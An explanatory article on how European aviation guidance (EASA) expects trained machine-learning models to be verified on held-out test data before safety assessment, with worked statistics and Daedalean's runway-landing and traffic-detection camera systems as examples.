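# Learning process verification: checking a trained model before safety assessment

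## What is checked after training, and what the safety assessment needs

Learning process verification is a step in developing a machine-learning system in which engineers test a finished model on data they kept out of its development. They record how often the model is wrong, on which inputs and, as far as they can tell, why. They pass the results to a safety assessment, the analysis used to decide whether the whole aircraft, car or other system is acceptably safe. The name comes from European aviation.

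An aircraft might carry a detector trained to draw a box around every other aircraft in its camera images. Once training ends, the detector no longer changes. Whoever assesses the aircraft's safety needs to know how often the detector misses another aircraft and how often it reports one where there is only cloud. They also need to know whether misses are more common at dusk, how a wet lens affects the output, and whether the detector responds to aircraft or to something that happened to appear with them in the training images. Engineers can't work these things out from the detector's design, so they have to measure them.

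### Training, validation and test data

Developers of such a model divide their data into three sets. They use the training data set to fit the model's parameters, the numbers (called weights in a neural network) that determine how it turns an input into an output. They use the validation data set to compare candidate models and choose settings such as the number of layers. They use the test data set only to evaluate the chosen model. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) asks for all three sets in its concept paper on machine learning, a preliminary guidance document for companies seeking approval for such systems.

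A model's measured error on the training and validation sets tends to be lower than its true error. Training fits the parameters to the training examples, including their accidental features, so a low training error may reflect little more than memorisation. Choosing the model with the lowest validation error biases that error downwards. Suppose a team trains 50 candidates, each with a true error rate of 5%, and their mistakes are unrelated. On 1,000 validation images, the measured error rates will vary around 5% by chance, and the lowest will typically be near 3.5%. The team picks that candidate, but its true error rate is still 5%. Testing a single model, chosen beforehand, on new images gives an unbiased estimate, meaning that the measured error, averaged over all the test sets the team might have drawn, equals the true error.

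This holds only if the test data follow the same distribution as the inputs in service and are independent of the development data. Removing duplicates is not enough to make them independent. Two consecutive video frames from one flight are almost the same picture, and if one is in the training set and the other in the test set, the test partly measures what the model has memorized. EASA therefore also asks for a degree of statistical independence. If the team corrects the data or changes the settings because of a poor test result, the test set has influenced the next model, and EASA warns that the team may then need a new one.

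Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson (2019) note in *Assuring the Machine Learning Lifecycle* that verification data may include examples that engineers picked to demonstrate a particular point. Such examples are useful, but they skew the average error rate. If half the test images show fog, the overall error rate is a poor estimate of the error rate on an aircraft that meets fog on one flight in fifty. Engineers have to report results for the representative sample and the hand-picked cases separately, or reweight the examples to match operating conditions.

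The difference between the error measured during development and the error expected in operation is the generalisation gap. EASA writes it as

G = |E_out − E_in|

where E_in is the error on the training data and E_out the expected error in operation. A small gap does not make a model good, since both errors may be large. It means that the development figures are a fair guide to service, and the test set provides a way of checking that.

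### The W-shaped process

Ordinary avionics software follows a V-shaped process. Down the left arm, engineers break the requirements for the aircraft into requirements for its systems and then for individual pieces of software, and at the bottom they write the code. Up the right arm, they test each level against the requirements for that level. The process for machine learning keeps the outer arms and inserts the work on data and learning between them, which turns the V into a W. Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues (2024), in *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II*, give the inserted steps in this order:

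1. Data management: engineers collect, label and process the data and create the three sets.
2. Learning process management: they choose the metrics, the candidate architectures and the strategy for selecting a model, and set up the hardware and software for training.
3. Model training: they train and validate in repeated rounds until they have a best-performing model.
4. Learning process verification: they evaluate that single trained model on the test data.
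5. Model implementation: they convert the trained model into the inference model, the version that runs on the target device.
6. Inference model verification and integration: they check execution time and memory use, and confirm that the converted model still performs as required.
7. Independent data and learning verification: they check that the team used the data correctly throughout and that the data match the requirements.

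The fourth step checks the model before conversion, so its results do not automatically apply to the converted model. For instance, engineers may store the weights with fewer digits to save memory, which can change some outputs. EASA wants any optimisation that affects behaviour to go back to the learning stage, so that the verification covers it. The conventional parts of the system go through the ordinary V-shaped process in parallel.

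The V needed extending because it relies on tracing requirements to code. In conventional software, an engineer can take a requirement such as "suppress the warning below 300 metres", point to the lines that implement it, and check which requirement every other line serves. A neural network has no line for "ignore birds". It learns how to treat birds from the training examples, and that behaviour is stored across a very large number of weights, most of which also affect how it treats everything else. Measuring how much of the code the tests exercise does not help much either, because a single picture runs through nearly all of the arithmetic in a typical image network. EASA therefore bases the argument mainly on the data, the learning process and the verification of the trained model.

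### Origin and naming of the step

The W-shaped process came out of a joint project between EASA and Daedalean, a Swiss company that develops autonomous flight control software. They published their first report in March 2020. EASA described it as a first major step towards defining "learning assurance", its term for the planned work by which a developer shows that it has found and corrected the errors in a learning process. A second project ran from July 2020 to May 2021, and the current version of its report dates from January 2024. In that report, Cima and colleagues describe how "a single trained model" is evaluated on the test data. The evaluation covers both how well the model's performance generalises and its failure cases, "which can then be fed to a safety assessment". A failure case is an input, or a describable group of inputs, on which the output breaks a requirement.

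Cima and colleagues call this step "learning process validation" in the text of their report but "learning process verification" in their diagram of the W. EASA's slides on the first project also use "learning process verification". In a footnote, Cima and colleagues correct the 2020 report, saying its wording was misleading because the cycle of training and validation belongs to the training step and does not involve the test set.

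Some of the confusion comes from the word "validation". Ashmore and colleagues point out that in machine learning it means the frequent evaluation of a model by its own developers during training, while in software engineering it means an independent assessment of whether a system meets its users' needs. EASA's concept paper distinguishes more clearly between "learning process validation", which is the work with the validation data during training, and "learning process verification", which is the evaluation on the test data.

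EASA has since begun to turn the guidance into regulation, proposing detailed specifications on AI trustworthiness in response to the European Union's AI Act. According to Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025), a second proposal, planned for 2026, would apply this general framework to the rules for individual aviation domains.

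### Conditions, behaviour and explanations

A test result means little without a statement of the conditions it covers. The operational design domain (ODD) is the stated range of conditions in which the model should work. EASA defines it through operating parameters, each with a range and a distribution. The range of one parameter can depend on the value of another. For a camera-based landing aid, the ODD might specify daylight, visibility above five kilometres and a range of approach angles.

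An edge case is an input with a rare value on one of these parameters, usually near its limit, such as an approach with the sun just above the horizon. A corner case has rare values on at least two, such as the same low sun over a snow-covered runway. Corner cases are especially hard to test because there are many combinations and few examples of each. An out-of-distribution input is unlike the data for which engineers designed and tested the model, such as an image from a replacement camera with different colours. Such an input can lie inside the stated ODD if the team listed the condition but didn't collect data for it, or left the relevant parameter out of the definition.

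Stability concerns small, ordinary fluctuations of the input. EASA defines it with two tolerances, δ for the input and ε for the output:

‖x′ − x‖ < δ ⇒ ‖f(x′) − f(x)‖ < ε

Here x is an input, x′ a slightly altered copy and f the model. If x′ differs from x by less than δ, the outputs must differ by less than ε. For the aircraft detector, a little sensor noise should move the box by a pixel or two, not make it vanish. The condition does not require the output to be correct, so a detector that never reports anything satisfies it.

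Robustness means behaving acceptably under adverse conditions, such as fog. EASA includes edge and corner cases, out-of-distribution inputs and deliberate attacks among these conditions. In its example of an attack, someone projects images onto a runway so that a landing aid warns the pilot of an object that is not there.

EASA defines explainability as the capability to give people understandable, reliable and relevant information on how a system produces its results. Pilots need this information in flight, and developers need it earlier to find out whether the model relies on the wrong features. Cima and colleagues cite folklore about a tank detector that relied solely on the time of day. If all the photographs with tanks were taken at one time of day and all those without at another, the detector would have scored very well on a test set drawn from the same collection. Their own example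 is an aircraft detector that labelled a traffic cone as a helicopter. Its training images showed a type of helicopter whose rotor rests on a part shaped much like a cone. They also warn that explanation methods, applied blindly, can create confidence without justifying it.

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Ashmore and colleagues use the broader term "assurance case". For a traffic warning system, the top claim might be that, in daylight, pilots receive a warning in time to avoid other aircraft. Narrower claims would support it, each with its own evidence, such as test results for the detector, timing measurements for the processor, and simulator trials of the pilots' reactions.

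### What the safety assessment does with the results

A safety assessment starts from the functions of the whole system. Analysts list the ways each function can fail, trace the consequences for the people involved, and grade their severity. In aviation, the grades run from minor through major and hazardous to catastrophic. Failures with worse effects must be rarer. The analysts use these grades to set safety objectives, which may include a maximum rate for each failure, and choose a system design that can meet them. They also assign assurance levels, which determine how strict the development has to be. They then check that the finished system meets the objectives.

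Analysts normally assign no failure probability to conventional software. They treat random failure as a property of hardware and rely on disciplined development to keep errors out of the code. This is not enough for a learned model, which will give some wrong answers even when every component works as built. EASA therefore wants developers to use performance on the test data to estimate conservatively how often each kind of model failure will occur, wherever the safety assessment needs numbers.

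The estimate has to distinguish between kinds of error, because they can differ in severity and so in how often they are permitted. A missed aircraft can leave a pilot without a warning, while a false alarm distracts the pilot and may prompt a needless manoeuvre. A single accuracy figure that merges the two is of little use to the analyst.

Each rate also needs an uncertainty estimate. If a detector misses 20 of 1,000 independent test aircraft, the measured rate is 2%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from roughly 1% to 3%. Even with no misses in 1,000 trials, the upper 95% confidence limit is about 0.3%. Testing the model alone therefore cannot show that it meets a very low permitted rate, so the rest of the system has to reduce errors further, for example through a tracking program that combines many images. More training data cannot fix every error, either. Cima and colleagues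 show a helicopter that occupies one pixel of a 12-megapixel image, and training cannot recover detail that the camera did not record.

Analysts also need to know where failures cluster. A detector can miss 2% of aircraft overall but 30% of those at dusk, if dusk accounts for 5% of the test set and the detector misses only about 0.5% of the rest. Clustering also reduces the help analysts can expect from other components. If errors were independent and occurred in 2% of images, three misses in a row would occur about eight times in a million. But dusk persists from one image to the next, so the misses it causes are not independent and this calculation doesn't apply. Cima and colleagues therefore recommend studying average errors over separate parts of the operating space. Once analysts know the weak region, they can restrict the system's use there, change its design or ask for more training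 data.

The assessment must also account for what the tests left out. The University of York's guidance page on autonomous systems, *Verification of the learned model*, calls for evidence on all defined operating scenarios and acknowledges that engineers have to make assumptions about the environment that are difficult to verify. If the ODD omits a condition that matters, a representative sample of the ODD will omit it too. The measured error rates give no assurance for inputs outside the ODD, so EASA expects the system to detect such inputs and have another way to stay safe. EASA also concedes that, even inside the ODD, relating probabilities in machine learning to those in a safety analysis is difficult and needs further investigation.

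## The European aviation regulator's list of checks

EASA's concept paper sets out learning process verification as a numbered list of objectives, most of them followed by a description of the evidence EASA expects to accept. The latest final version, Issue 02, dates from March 2024 and covers systems that assist people or work alongside them under human oversight. It is guidance for applicants, the companies seeking approval, and has no legal force of its own. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, by Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, reports that EASA nevertheless applies it to real projects through special conditions and project-specific review documents. The three work for Leonardo Helicopters, Airbus Helicopters and the avionics supplier Collins Aerospace.

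Under objective LM-02, the applicant chooses metrics and acceptable levels for bias, variance, stability and robustness before training begins, and states the performance it expects on each data set. EASA leaves these levels to the applicant because they generally depend on how the model will be used. Verification therefore compares the model with the applicant's own limits, and whoever reviews the safety assessment has to judge whether those limits were strict enough.

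### Errors and requirements

Objective LM-08 concerns bias and variance. A model has high bias if it is too simple to capture the pattern in the data. It has high variance if it fits its particular training set so closely that slightly different data would have produced a quite different model. To estimate both for a family of models, the applicant can retrain on different subsets of the data and compare the results. For the model the applicant selects, EASA uses simpler measures, the mean of the training error for bias and the statistical variance of that error for variance. The evidence is a record showing that both stay within the levels set under LM-02.

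The mean and variance of the error are most informative when errors are quantities. Suppose one altitude estimator is always wrong by 10 metres, while another is exact 95% of the time and wrong by 200 metres otherwise. Both have a mean error of 10 metres, but only the second has a large variance. If each answer is simply right or wrong, the mean is the error rate p and the variance over the training examples is p(1 − p), so the variance adds no information. The applicant must also search the training errors for systematic patterns, which doesn't involve the test set. One such pattern would be boxes that sit too low whenever an aircraft is banking.

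Under LM-09, the applicant runs the trained model on the test data, documents its performance and passes the results to the safety assessment. The results must use the metrics the applicant defined for that assessment. If the applicant used a different metric for its generalisation bound, it must explain the difference. For example, a bound on the share of images with any kind of error does not directly give the rate of missed aircraft.

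EASA prefers real test data, with synthetic data added where real examples are hard to obtain, such as at the limits of what the aircraft can do. It makes an exception for surrogate models, which imitate a slower and more detailed simulation and may be tested entirely on data from that simulation. *Formulating an Engineering Framework for Future AI Certification in Aviation* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2025) explains that EASA's ODD describes the conditions for the machine-learning part alone and can be wider than the conditions the whole system will meet. The extra variety can improve the model near the borders, but the average error over the wider range is then not the average error in service.

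LM-10 calls for tests derived from the written requirements. If a requirement states that the detector must find a small aircraft at three kilometres in daylight, the applicant needs test cases with small aircraft at that distance in daylight, and a result for each. The applicant also needs an analysis showing that every requirement has at least one test case. LM-10 covers only requirements that engineers can check on the trained model. They check others, such as a limit on processing time, later, when the inference model runs on its target device.

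### Stability and robustness

EASA separates the stability of the learning algorithm from the stability of the model it produces. For LM-11, the applicant studies how incidental changes affect training: changes to a few data points, some added noise, a few wrong labels, different random starting weights or a different optimisation method. Repeated training runs are the natural evidence. If ten runs with different starting weights give miss rates between 1.8% and 2.2%, the process is repeatable. If one of them gives 6%, the quality of the delivered model was partly luck, and a later retraining could produce a worse model even with better data.

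For LM-12, the applicant tests whether the finished model remains stable under small alterations, such as sensor noise, throughout the ODD, including edge and corner cases. The size of the alterations must be representative of the ODD. Testing only midday images would not meet the objective, because a detector that is stable under noise at midday might lose distant aircraft under the same noise at dusk, when contrast is lower.

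For the robustness check, LM-13, the applicant tests the model on adverse conditions inside the ODD, out-of-distribution inputs and "adversarial" cases. EASA defines adversarial cases as those that do not come from the requirements but may still upset the expected behaviour, so they are not limited to deliberate attacks. Engineers can find such cases by using an optimisation program to search for altered inputs on which the model fails. EASA suggests adding these inputs to the data and retraining the model.

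EASA also considers formal methods promising for this objective. These methods prove mathematically that a property holds for every input in some region, including inputs nobody has tried. EASA notes that, in the current state of research, they appear limited to local evaluations. For example, an engineer may be able to prove that changing each pixel's brightness by up to 1% never makes the detector lose the aircraft in one particular image, but that proof does not cover other images. Engineers can check the whole input range only for some small networks with a handful of inputs.

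### Explanations, description and completeness

Tests based on requirements often miss behaviour that nobody thought to write a requirement about. EASA partly addresses this through development explainability, which means explaining a model in technical terms to its engineers and certifiers. EASA notes that two of its explainability objectives, EXP-02 and EXP-03, strengthen the case that the model has no unintended function. Bezzecchi and colleagues list what an applicant might do: choose a more interpretable architecture, produce heatmaps that mark the influential parts of an image, extract approximate rules from a network, and document in the safety analysis how outputs relate to inputs. If heatmaps for the aircraft detector repeatedly highlighted the horizon, engineers would have reason to look for a dependence that the accuracy figures had not revealed. Where a model cannot be fully understood,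 EASA expects additional safety measures to limit the remaining risk.

After verification, the applicant records a description of the resulting model under LM-15. The engineers who build the inference model work from this description, so it has to be precise enough for them to reproduce what the applicant tested. In practice, it has to include at least the architecture, the final weights and any processing of the data before and after the network. Even a small ambiguity, such as in the order of the colour channels, could lead the engineers to build a different model from the one that tested well.

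LM-16 comes later, in the independent check at the end of the W-shaped process. The applicant confirms that the test procedures and results were correct, justifies any discrepancies, and shows that the tests covered all requirements. The stability tests must have covered the whole ODD, and the performance evaluation all pairs of ODD parameters.

The requirement to cover pairs of parameters is a compromise. Suppose an ODD has ten parameters, such as visibility, sun angle and distance, and the applicant divides each into five ranges. Testing every full combination would take almost 10 million conditions. There are 45 pairs of parameters, each with 25 combinations of ranges, or 1,125 combinations in all. Each image has a value for all ten parameters and so covers 45 of these combinations, so a few dozen well-chosen conditions can cover them all.

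This kind of coverage includes corner cases with two unusual values, but it can miss a failure that needs three, such as low sun, snow and a wet lens together. It also does not establish a failure rate for each pair. EASA sets no minimum number of images per combination, and an applicant would need about 300 independent images of one combination, with no failures, to show with 95% confidence that its failure rate is below 1%.

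### Bounds on the generalisation gap

Before training, under LM-04, the applicant has to provide a quantified limit on the generalisation gap. After training, under LM-14, it has to check that limit on the test data. The gap G depends on the model f and on its training data D_train. A training set is a random sample, and an unlucky one can mislead, so no limit on the gap is certain. A generalisation bound therefore has two tolerances:

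P(G(f, D_train) < ε) > 1 − δ

With ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, at least 95% of the training sets the applicant might have drawn would produce a model whose gap is under one percentage point.

Statistical learning theory offers a way to obtain such a bound before any testing. It uses the Vapnik–Chervonenkis or VC dimension, a measure of how flexible a family of models is. For models that answer yes or no, it is the largest number of points for which the family can produce every possible pattern of answers. Straight lines in a plane have a VC dimension of 3: a line can split three suitably placed points in all eight ways, but no arrangement of four points allows all sixteen. EASA gives this bound:

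G(f̂, D_train) < √[ (d_vc · log(2|D_train| / d_vc) + log(1/δ)) / |D_train| ]

Here f̂ is the trained model, d_vc the VC dimension of its family and |D_train| the number of training examples.

For a family with a VC dimension of 1 million, a modest figure for a modern neural network, and 1 million training examples, the first term in the numerator is 1 million × log 2, or about 693,000. The second is only 3 for δ = 0.05. Dividing their sum by 1 million and taking the square root gives 0.83. The applicant can promise only that the error rate in service will be within 83 percentage points of the training error, which is useless. The applicant would need about 124 billion training examples to bring the bound down to 0.01.

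The bound is loose because it has to hold for every model in the family at once. Training picks a model after looking at the data, and a sufficiently flexible family will contain one that fits the data by chance. If the VC dimension is as large as the training set, the family may be able to reproduce any labels, even random ones, so a low training error is weak evidence that the model will work on new data. EASA acknowledges that for large models such as neural networks, the bounds are often too large without an unreasonable amount of training data. It leaves open the possibility of usable sharper bounds, for example through compressing the network into a simpler one, and expected the European research project MLEAP to help refine the accepted methods.

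### How large a test set has to be

In the meantime, EASA allows applicants to use bounds from the testing phase, which do not depend on the complexity of the model. The price is a large test set in addition to the training data. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability, shows how large. For one model, fixed before the test, and n independent test examples,

P(|E_test − E_out| ≥ ε) ≤ 2 exp(−2nε²)

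where E_test is the error rate on the test set. Setting the right-hand side to 0.05 and ε to 0.01 gives n = ln 40 / 0.0002, or about 18,400 examples. The number of weights does not enter the calculation. A network with a billion weights needs no more test examples than one with a thousand, because the test examines one finished model and training had no chance to fit the test data.

Hoeffding's inequality holds for any error rate, so it overestimates the sample needed when errors are rare. If the true rate is near 2%, about 750 independent examples are enough to estimate it to within one percentage point. An applicant could satisfy LM-14 by using a larger sample to narrow the range further. Suppose the training error was 1.2% and the applicant promised a gap of at most one point. If the applicant then finds 295 errors in 18,400 test images, a rate of 1.6%, the 95% range for the true rate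 runs from about 1.4% to 1.8%. The gap is therefore probably no more than 0.6 points, which is within the promised limit.

Very low failure rates are much harder to verify. If a model fails with probability p on each input, the chance of seeing no failure in n independent tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. This falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, so n tests without a failure show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/n. To show a rate below one in 10 million, an applicant needs about 30 million tests with no failures, or about 47 million with one.

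These figures assume that the test examples are independent and follow the same distribution as the inputs in service. A camera running at 30 frames per second records 30 million frames in under 280 hours, but most are near copies of the previous frame. If the scene changed enough to count as a new example only once a minute, the applicant would need 500,000 hours of flight, or 57 years of continuous recording, to collect 30 million examples. Tests of the model alone can therefore support claims of failure rates around one in a hundred or one in a thousand, and somewhat lower with great effort.

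### Why a repair can invalidate the test set

The same mathematics explains EASA's warning about reusing a test set after a repair. The guarantees above hold for a model that was final before anyone saw its test results, so they don't cover a model repaired after those results were seen.

An invented example shows how large the effect can be. Suppose a detector has 1,000 separate weaknesses, such as a certain glider against a certain cloud or a helicopter in front of a crane. Each occurs in one image out of 50,000, so together they cause failures on 2% of images. A test on 1,000 images will find about 20 failures, nearly all from different weaknesses. The team studies them, collects similar images, retrains the detector and repairs all 20 weaknesses without creating new ones. The failure rate on the old test set drops from 2% to zero, but in service it drops only to 1.96%, because 980 weaknesses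 remain. If the team treated the zero-failure result as if it came from new test images, the 3/n rule would put the failure rate below 0.3%, less than a sixth of the true value.

Real weaknesses are usually broader, and a repair may help with many related images. But the team can't measure how much it helps on the old test set, because they chose the repair to suit that set. Hiding the individual images and releasing only the score doesn't solve this problem. A team that keeps changing the model until the score is good enough is selecting on the test set, much as it would on a validation set.

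Some reuse of test data is legitimate if the team plans for it. If the team fixes ten candidate models in advance and tests them all on the same data, Hoeffding's inequality can cover the ten together, and the requirement for a margin of 0.01 rises from 18,400 examples to about 30,000. This does not work when the second candidate depends on the results of the first. In that case, the safe course is to move the old test images into the development data and test the repaired model on new ones. This is difficult for rare conditions, because the team may have already used most of the examples it could find. The same applies to the retraining that EASA suggests under LM-13, because adding adversarial inputs to the training data produces a new model, and the earlier model's results for accuracy, stability and robustness no longer describe it.

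### Objectives that are hard or impossible to verify

According to earlier work that Christensen and colleagues at the German Aerospace Center cite, the general process is sound, but some of EASA's objectives can only be verified empirically and others cannot be verified at all. They don't name these objectives, but the arithmetic and EASA's own remarks suggest some candidates.

LM-09 is empirical, which is acceptable as long as a test set can demonstrate the required failure rate. LM-12 and LM-13 are more problematic because an applicant is supposed to verify stability over the whole ODD, and even a greyscale image of 100 by 100 pixels has about 10^24,000 possible versions. Most would look like noise, but there are still far too many realistic ones to test. Proofs could in principle replace sampling, but EASA accepts that they currently cover only small neighbourhoods. LM-04 has the clearest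 problem, because the VC bound an applicant can calculate for a large neural network is usually too weak to be useful, and the alternative from the testing phase is again empirical.

EASA's concessions answer part of the criticism. An applicant who follows the list will have statistical evidence about the conditions it sampled, and proofs for a few small regions at most. *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), an essay on the opening chapters of EASA's next concept paper, says the agency openly admits that nobody can exhaustively verify a learned system. EASA's stated aim is to bound and manage the uncertainty. That is reasonable for a pilot's aid with a back-up, but it gives little support for a function whose single failure could destroy an aircraft, and EASA's restrictions reflect this. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, EASA will at first refuse applications whose machine-learning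 part contains items at the two highest assurance levels, A and B. For unsupervised learning, where the training data have no labels and generalisation is harder to demonstrate, it will initially allow nothing above level D or its equivalent in air traffic management.

Pérez-Castán, Pérez Sanz and colleagues (2022) found that the W-shaped process also lacked an analysis of time when they tried it on an air traffic control tool. In *Learning Assurance Analysis for Further Certification Process of Machine Learning Techniques*, they developed a tool that predicts when two aircraft will come closer together than the rules allow. It both classified pairs of aircraft and predicted numerical values, using extreme gradient boosting, which combines many small decision trees, each trained to reduce the errors left by those before it. The models' performance depended on when the prediction was made,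 so no single set of metrics suited every moment.

This affects what goes to the safety assessment under LM-09. Suppose such a tool finds 99% of conflicts two minutes ahead and 80% ten minutes ahead. An average of about 90% describes neither case, and a controller who needs several minutes to reroute traffic depends on the earlier, less accurate predictions. The study predates Issue 02, but the objectives in that issue would not automatically prevent the problem. An applicant could address it by making the time to the conflict an ODD parameter. Under the requirement to cover all pairs, the applicant would then have to report performance at short and long range, each combined with other conditions such as altitude or traffic density.

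### Status of the rules in December 2026

EASA's rulemaking on AI, task RMT.0742, is based on Issue 02, according to its terms of reference, EASA's *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*. EASA published the first result, Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, on 10 November 2025. AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence AI Consultation* (2025) reported a three-month comment period. The notice covers assistance to humans and human–AI teaming, and supervised and unsupervised learning, according to Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA’s first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation is now open*. Reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and reward, and generative AI are to follow. In a paper for a conference of aviation authorities in September 2026, EASA (2026) still described the notice as a proposal and did not mention the second notice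 planned for that year.

On 3 June 2026, EASA published Proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper. It adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI (systems that reason from explicitly stated knowledge) and advanced automation, where the human may be remote or absent. EASA (2026) called it the last concept paper planned under its current roadmap and asked for comments by 12 August. In early December, EASA's consultation page still listed it as a proposal. The objective numbers here are from Issue 02.

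The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has taken the opposite approach, starting with individual applications and leaving general standards for later. It settles new questions in issue papers, documents in which it and an applicant agree on how to show compliance. Bezzecchi and colleagues describe an issue paper for a small neural network from Collins Aerospace that recommends cruising altitudes to the pilot. Collins chose a low-criticality function (level D) and submitted a description of the network and its ODD, an account of the data and training, and test results. The FAA approved the resulting method of compliance. The precedent is encouraging but narrow, because the network only gives advice, which the pilot can ignore. One of the three authors works for Collins.

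The FAA wants applicants to write requirements for six characteristics of a trained model: precision, behaviour inside and outside the ODD, expected error, confidence in its outputs, sensitivity to changes in the input, and completeness of its data. Much of this overlaps with EASA's list. Expected error corresponds roughly to LM-09 and sensitivity to LM-12. LM-11, which concerns the training process rather than the finished model, has no counterpart in the FAA's list.

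Neither authority has settled how much evidence is enough. In *Recommendations on Evidence and Process for Certification of Learning-enabled Components in Aerospace*, a NASA report meant to inform the FAA, Agogino, Brat and colleagues (2024) list relevant kinds of evidence at length. They call for performance results during development, for the trained model, and for its executable version. But they expressly leave open what evidence would be sufficient for a given level of criticality.

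EUROCAE in Europe and SAE in the United States are writing a joint industry standard, numbered ED-324 and ARP6983, that is supposed to bring the two approaches together. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the first release will cover only levels C and D, because the working group has not agreed on guidance for A and B. EASA worries that the standard will come too late for its rulemaking, while the FAA objects that it emphasises the development process over the evaluation of the deployed product.

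EASA's worry about timing has some basis. Bezzecchi and colleagues expected ED-324 to be published in mid-2026. In early December, EUROCAE's *WG-114 Artificial Intelligence* page still listed it as a draft, with a target date of 31 December 2026 and a working group meeting on 7 December. The supporting information, the worked use cases and an analysis of what the standard lacks for reinforcement learning are due at the end of June 2027.

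## Runway and traffic detection: from test errors to the safety assessment

EASA leaves the choice of metrics and acceptable error levels to the applicant. Two camera systems from Daedalean show what this involves. One guides small aircraft towards a runway and was the running example in the company's 2020 report with EASA. The other detects nearby aircraft and is the example in the follow-up report by Cima and colleagues.

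Daedalean examined the landing system more closely in a project with the FAA from September 2020 to September 2021. *Neural Network Based Runway Landing Guidance for General Aviation Autoland* (Balduzzi, Ferrari Bravo and colleagues, 2021) describes the system's design, errors and flight tests. The FAA sponsored and published the report, but the findings are Daedalean's and do not represent FAA policy.

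### The landing system

A camera on the aircraft takes six 12-megapixel images a second. A neural network, the runway detector, draws a box around each runway it finds. Once the pilot has selected a runway, the software crops the image to the area around it and resizes the crop to 128 by 128 pixels. A second network, the runway extractor, turns the crop into six numbers that describe the runway's outline. Two give the vanishing point, where the sides of the runway would meet if extended. Three are angles, and the last is the distance in pixels from the vanishing point to the near end of the runway.

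Conventional software then combines the six numbers with the runway's width, which it looks up in a database, to calculate the aircraft's position and orientation. It needs the width because a narrow runway nearby can look the same as a wide one further away. A Kalman filter smooths the result by weighing each new measurement against a prediction from earlier ones. The pilot sees how far the aircraft is from the planned descent path.

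The system is meant for hard, marked runways in daylight and clear weather, with the sun at least 5° above the horizon and visibility of at least 4 km. It gives guidance from 2 to 0.3 nautical miles before the runway (about 3.7 km to 550 metres), on descent angles between 2.5° and 8°.

The system requirements limit the error in the aircraft's position, but the extractor outputs angles and pixel distances. Engineers therefore have to work out how large an error in each output they can accept. The calculated height, for example, depends on the angle between the two sides of the runway in the image. For a level camera in line with the runway,

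θ = 2 arctan(w / 2h)

where θ is the angle, w the runway's width and h the camera's height above it. One nautical mile before a 23-metre-wide runway, an aircraft on a 4° descent is about 130 metres up, and θ is about 10.1°. If the network overestimates θ by 1°, the calculated height is about 12 metres too low. A requirement that allowed a 12-metre height error at this distance would therefore limit the error in θ to about 1°, before any smoothing.

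The same reasoning influenced the choice of outputs. Balduzzi and colleagues decided against using the runway's four corners alone, because trees can hide a corner and a small error in locating one can cause a large error in height.

For each output, they track the median error and the 95th percentile, the value that only 5% of errors exceed. They also check the extractor's uncertainty estimate. The extractor consists of four networks trained from different starting weights, and its estimate grows when they disagree. If the errors follow a normal distribution and the estimate is right, about 68% of errors should be smaller than the estimated standard deviation.

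### How the landing network's errors depended on the runway

The team used more than 200,000 real images from 14 airports and more than 30,000 synthetic ones. Labelling the real images by hand took roughly 20 seconds each. The team did not prepare a test set, because the system was still in its design phase and a suitable set would have been expensive. It used the validation sets for learning process verification instead. Those sets had already guided development, so the results may be somewhat optimistic.

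The validation sets differ in how closely they resemble the training data. The table gives errors in the angle between the runway's sides. Balduzzi and colleagues computed these errors partway through training to illustrate their metrics.

| Validation set | Median error | 95th percentile | Errors within the reported standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random real images kept out of training | 0.4° | 1.8° | 78% |
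| Whole approaches, Buochs (Switzerland) | 0.5° | 2.0° | 77% |
| Whole approaches, Valkaria (Florida) | 0.4° | 1.1° | 75% |
| Whole approaches, Brno (Czech Republic) | 0.9° | 1.9° | 42% |
| Runways absent from the training data | 1.7° | 6.6° | 22% |

A random test image may have been taken a fraction of a second before or after a training image, so the first row mostly shows how well the network handles images very similar to those it was trained on. On unfamiliar runways, the median error was more than four times as large. In the example above, an error of 1.7° would put the calculated height about 19 metres too low. If the team had tested only on random images, it would have given the safety assessment an error figure that holds only at familiar airports.

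The last column matters because the Kalman filter weights each measurement by its reported uncertainty. On unfamiliar runways, where the network is least accurate, only 22% of errors fell within the reported standard deviation. If the errors were normally distributed around zero, their true spread would be about 3.6 times the reported one. Because the weight depends on the square of the spread, the filter would give these measurements about 13 times too much weight.

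Balduzzi and colleagues conclude that the network generalises well on runways it has seen in training, but has memorised some aspects of them. They recommend collecting data from more runways, simplifying the model or varying the training images more. The Brno results suggest some caution even about how well the network generalises on runways it has seen. Although the team had training data from that runway, the median error was twice that on the random images and the network was clearly overconfident.

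The team also examined the images with the largest errors, which fell into three groups. In some, the runway was so far away that it looked small and blurred, with almost parallel sides. In others, the aircraft was closer than the 0.3-mile limit, where the picture changes quickly and training examples were scarce. In the third group, the network was right and the human label was wrong. The safety assessment needs to treat these groups differently, because the distant cases reflect a limit of the camera, the close ones lie outside the operating conditions, and the labelling errors are not failures of the network.

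Some conditions had no data. The team divided the range of each position parameter into ten intervals, which gave 1,000 combinations, and found images for only about 700. The combinations without images were mostly dangerous situations, such as flying close to the runway at a large angle to it. Images from bad weather were also scarce. Engineers must either exclude the empty combinations from the operating conditions or test them another way, such as in simulation.

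### The traffic detector

Daedalean's traffic detector can supplement existing collision warning systems, which rely on equipment in the other aircraft, by finding aircraft that lack this equipment. Conventional software cuts each 12-megapixel image into tiles of 512 by 512 pixels. For each tile, a neural network outputs a set of boxes, each with a category, such as aeroplane, helicopter or drone, and a confidence value. The system is for visual flight in good weather, from an hour after sunrise to an hour before sunset, and at least 300 feet above the ground.

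Here, too, the metric has to follow from what the pilot needs. Suppose two aircraft approach each other at a combined 120 metres per second and the pilot needs 20 seconds of warning. The system must then report the other aircraft at 2.4 km. If the system needs three seconds of detections before reporting an aircraft, the network must start detecting it at about 2.8 km. The safety assessment therefore needs the miss rate at that distance. The average miss rate over the whole test set could be much lower, because nearby aircraft are easier to detect.

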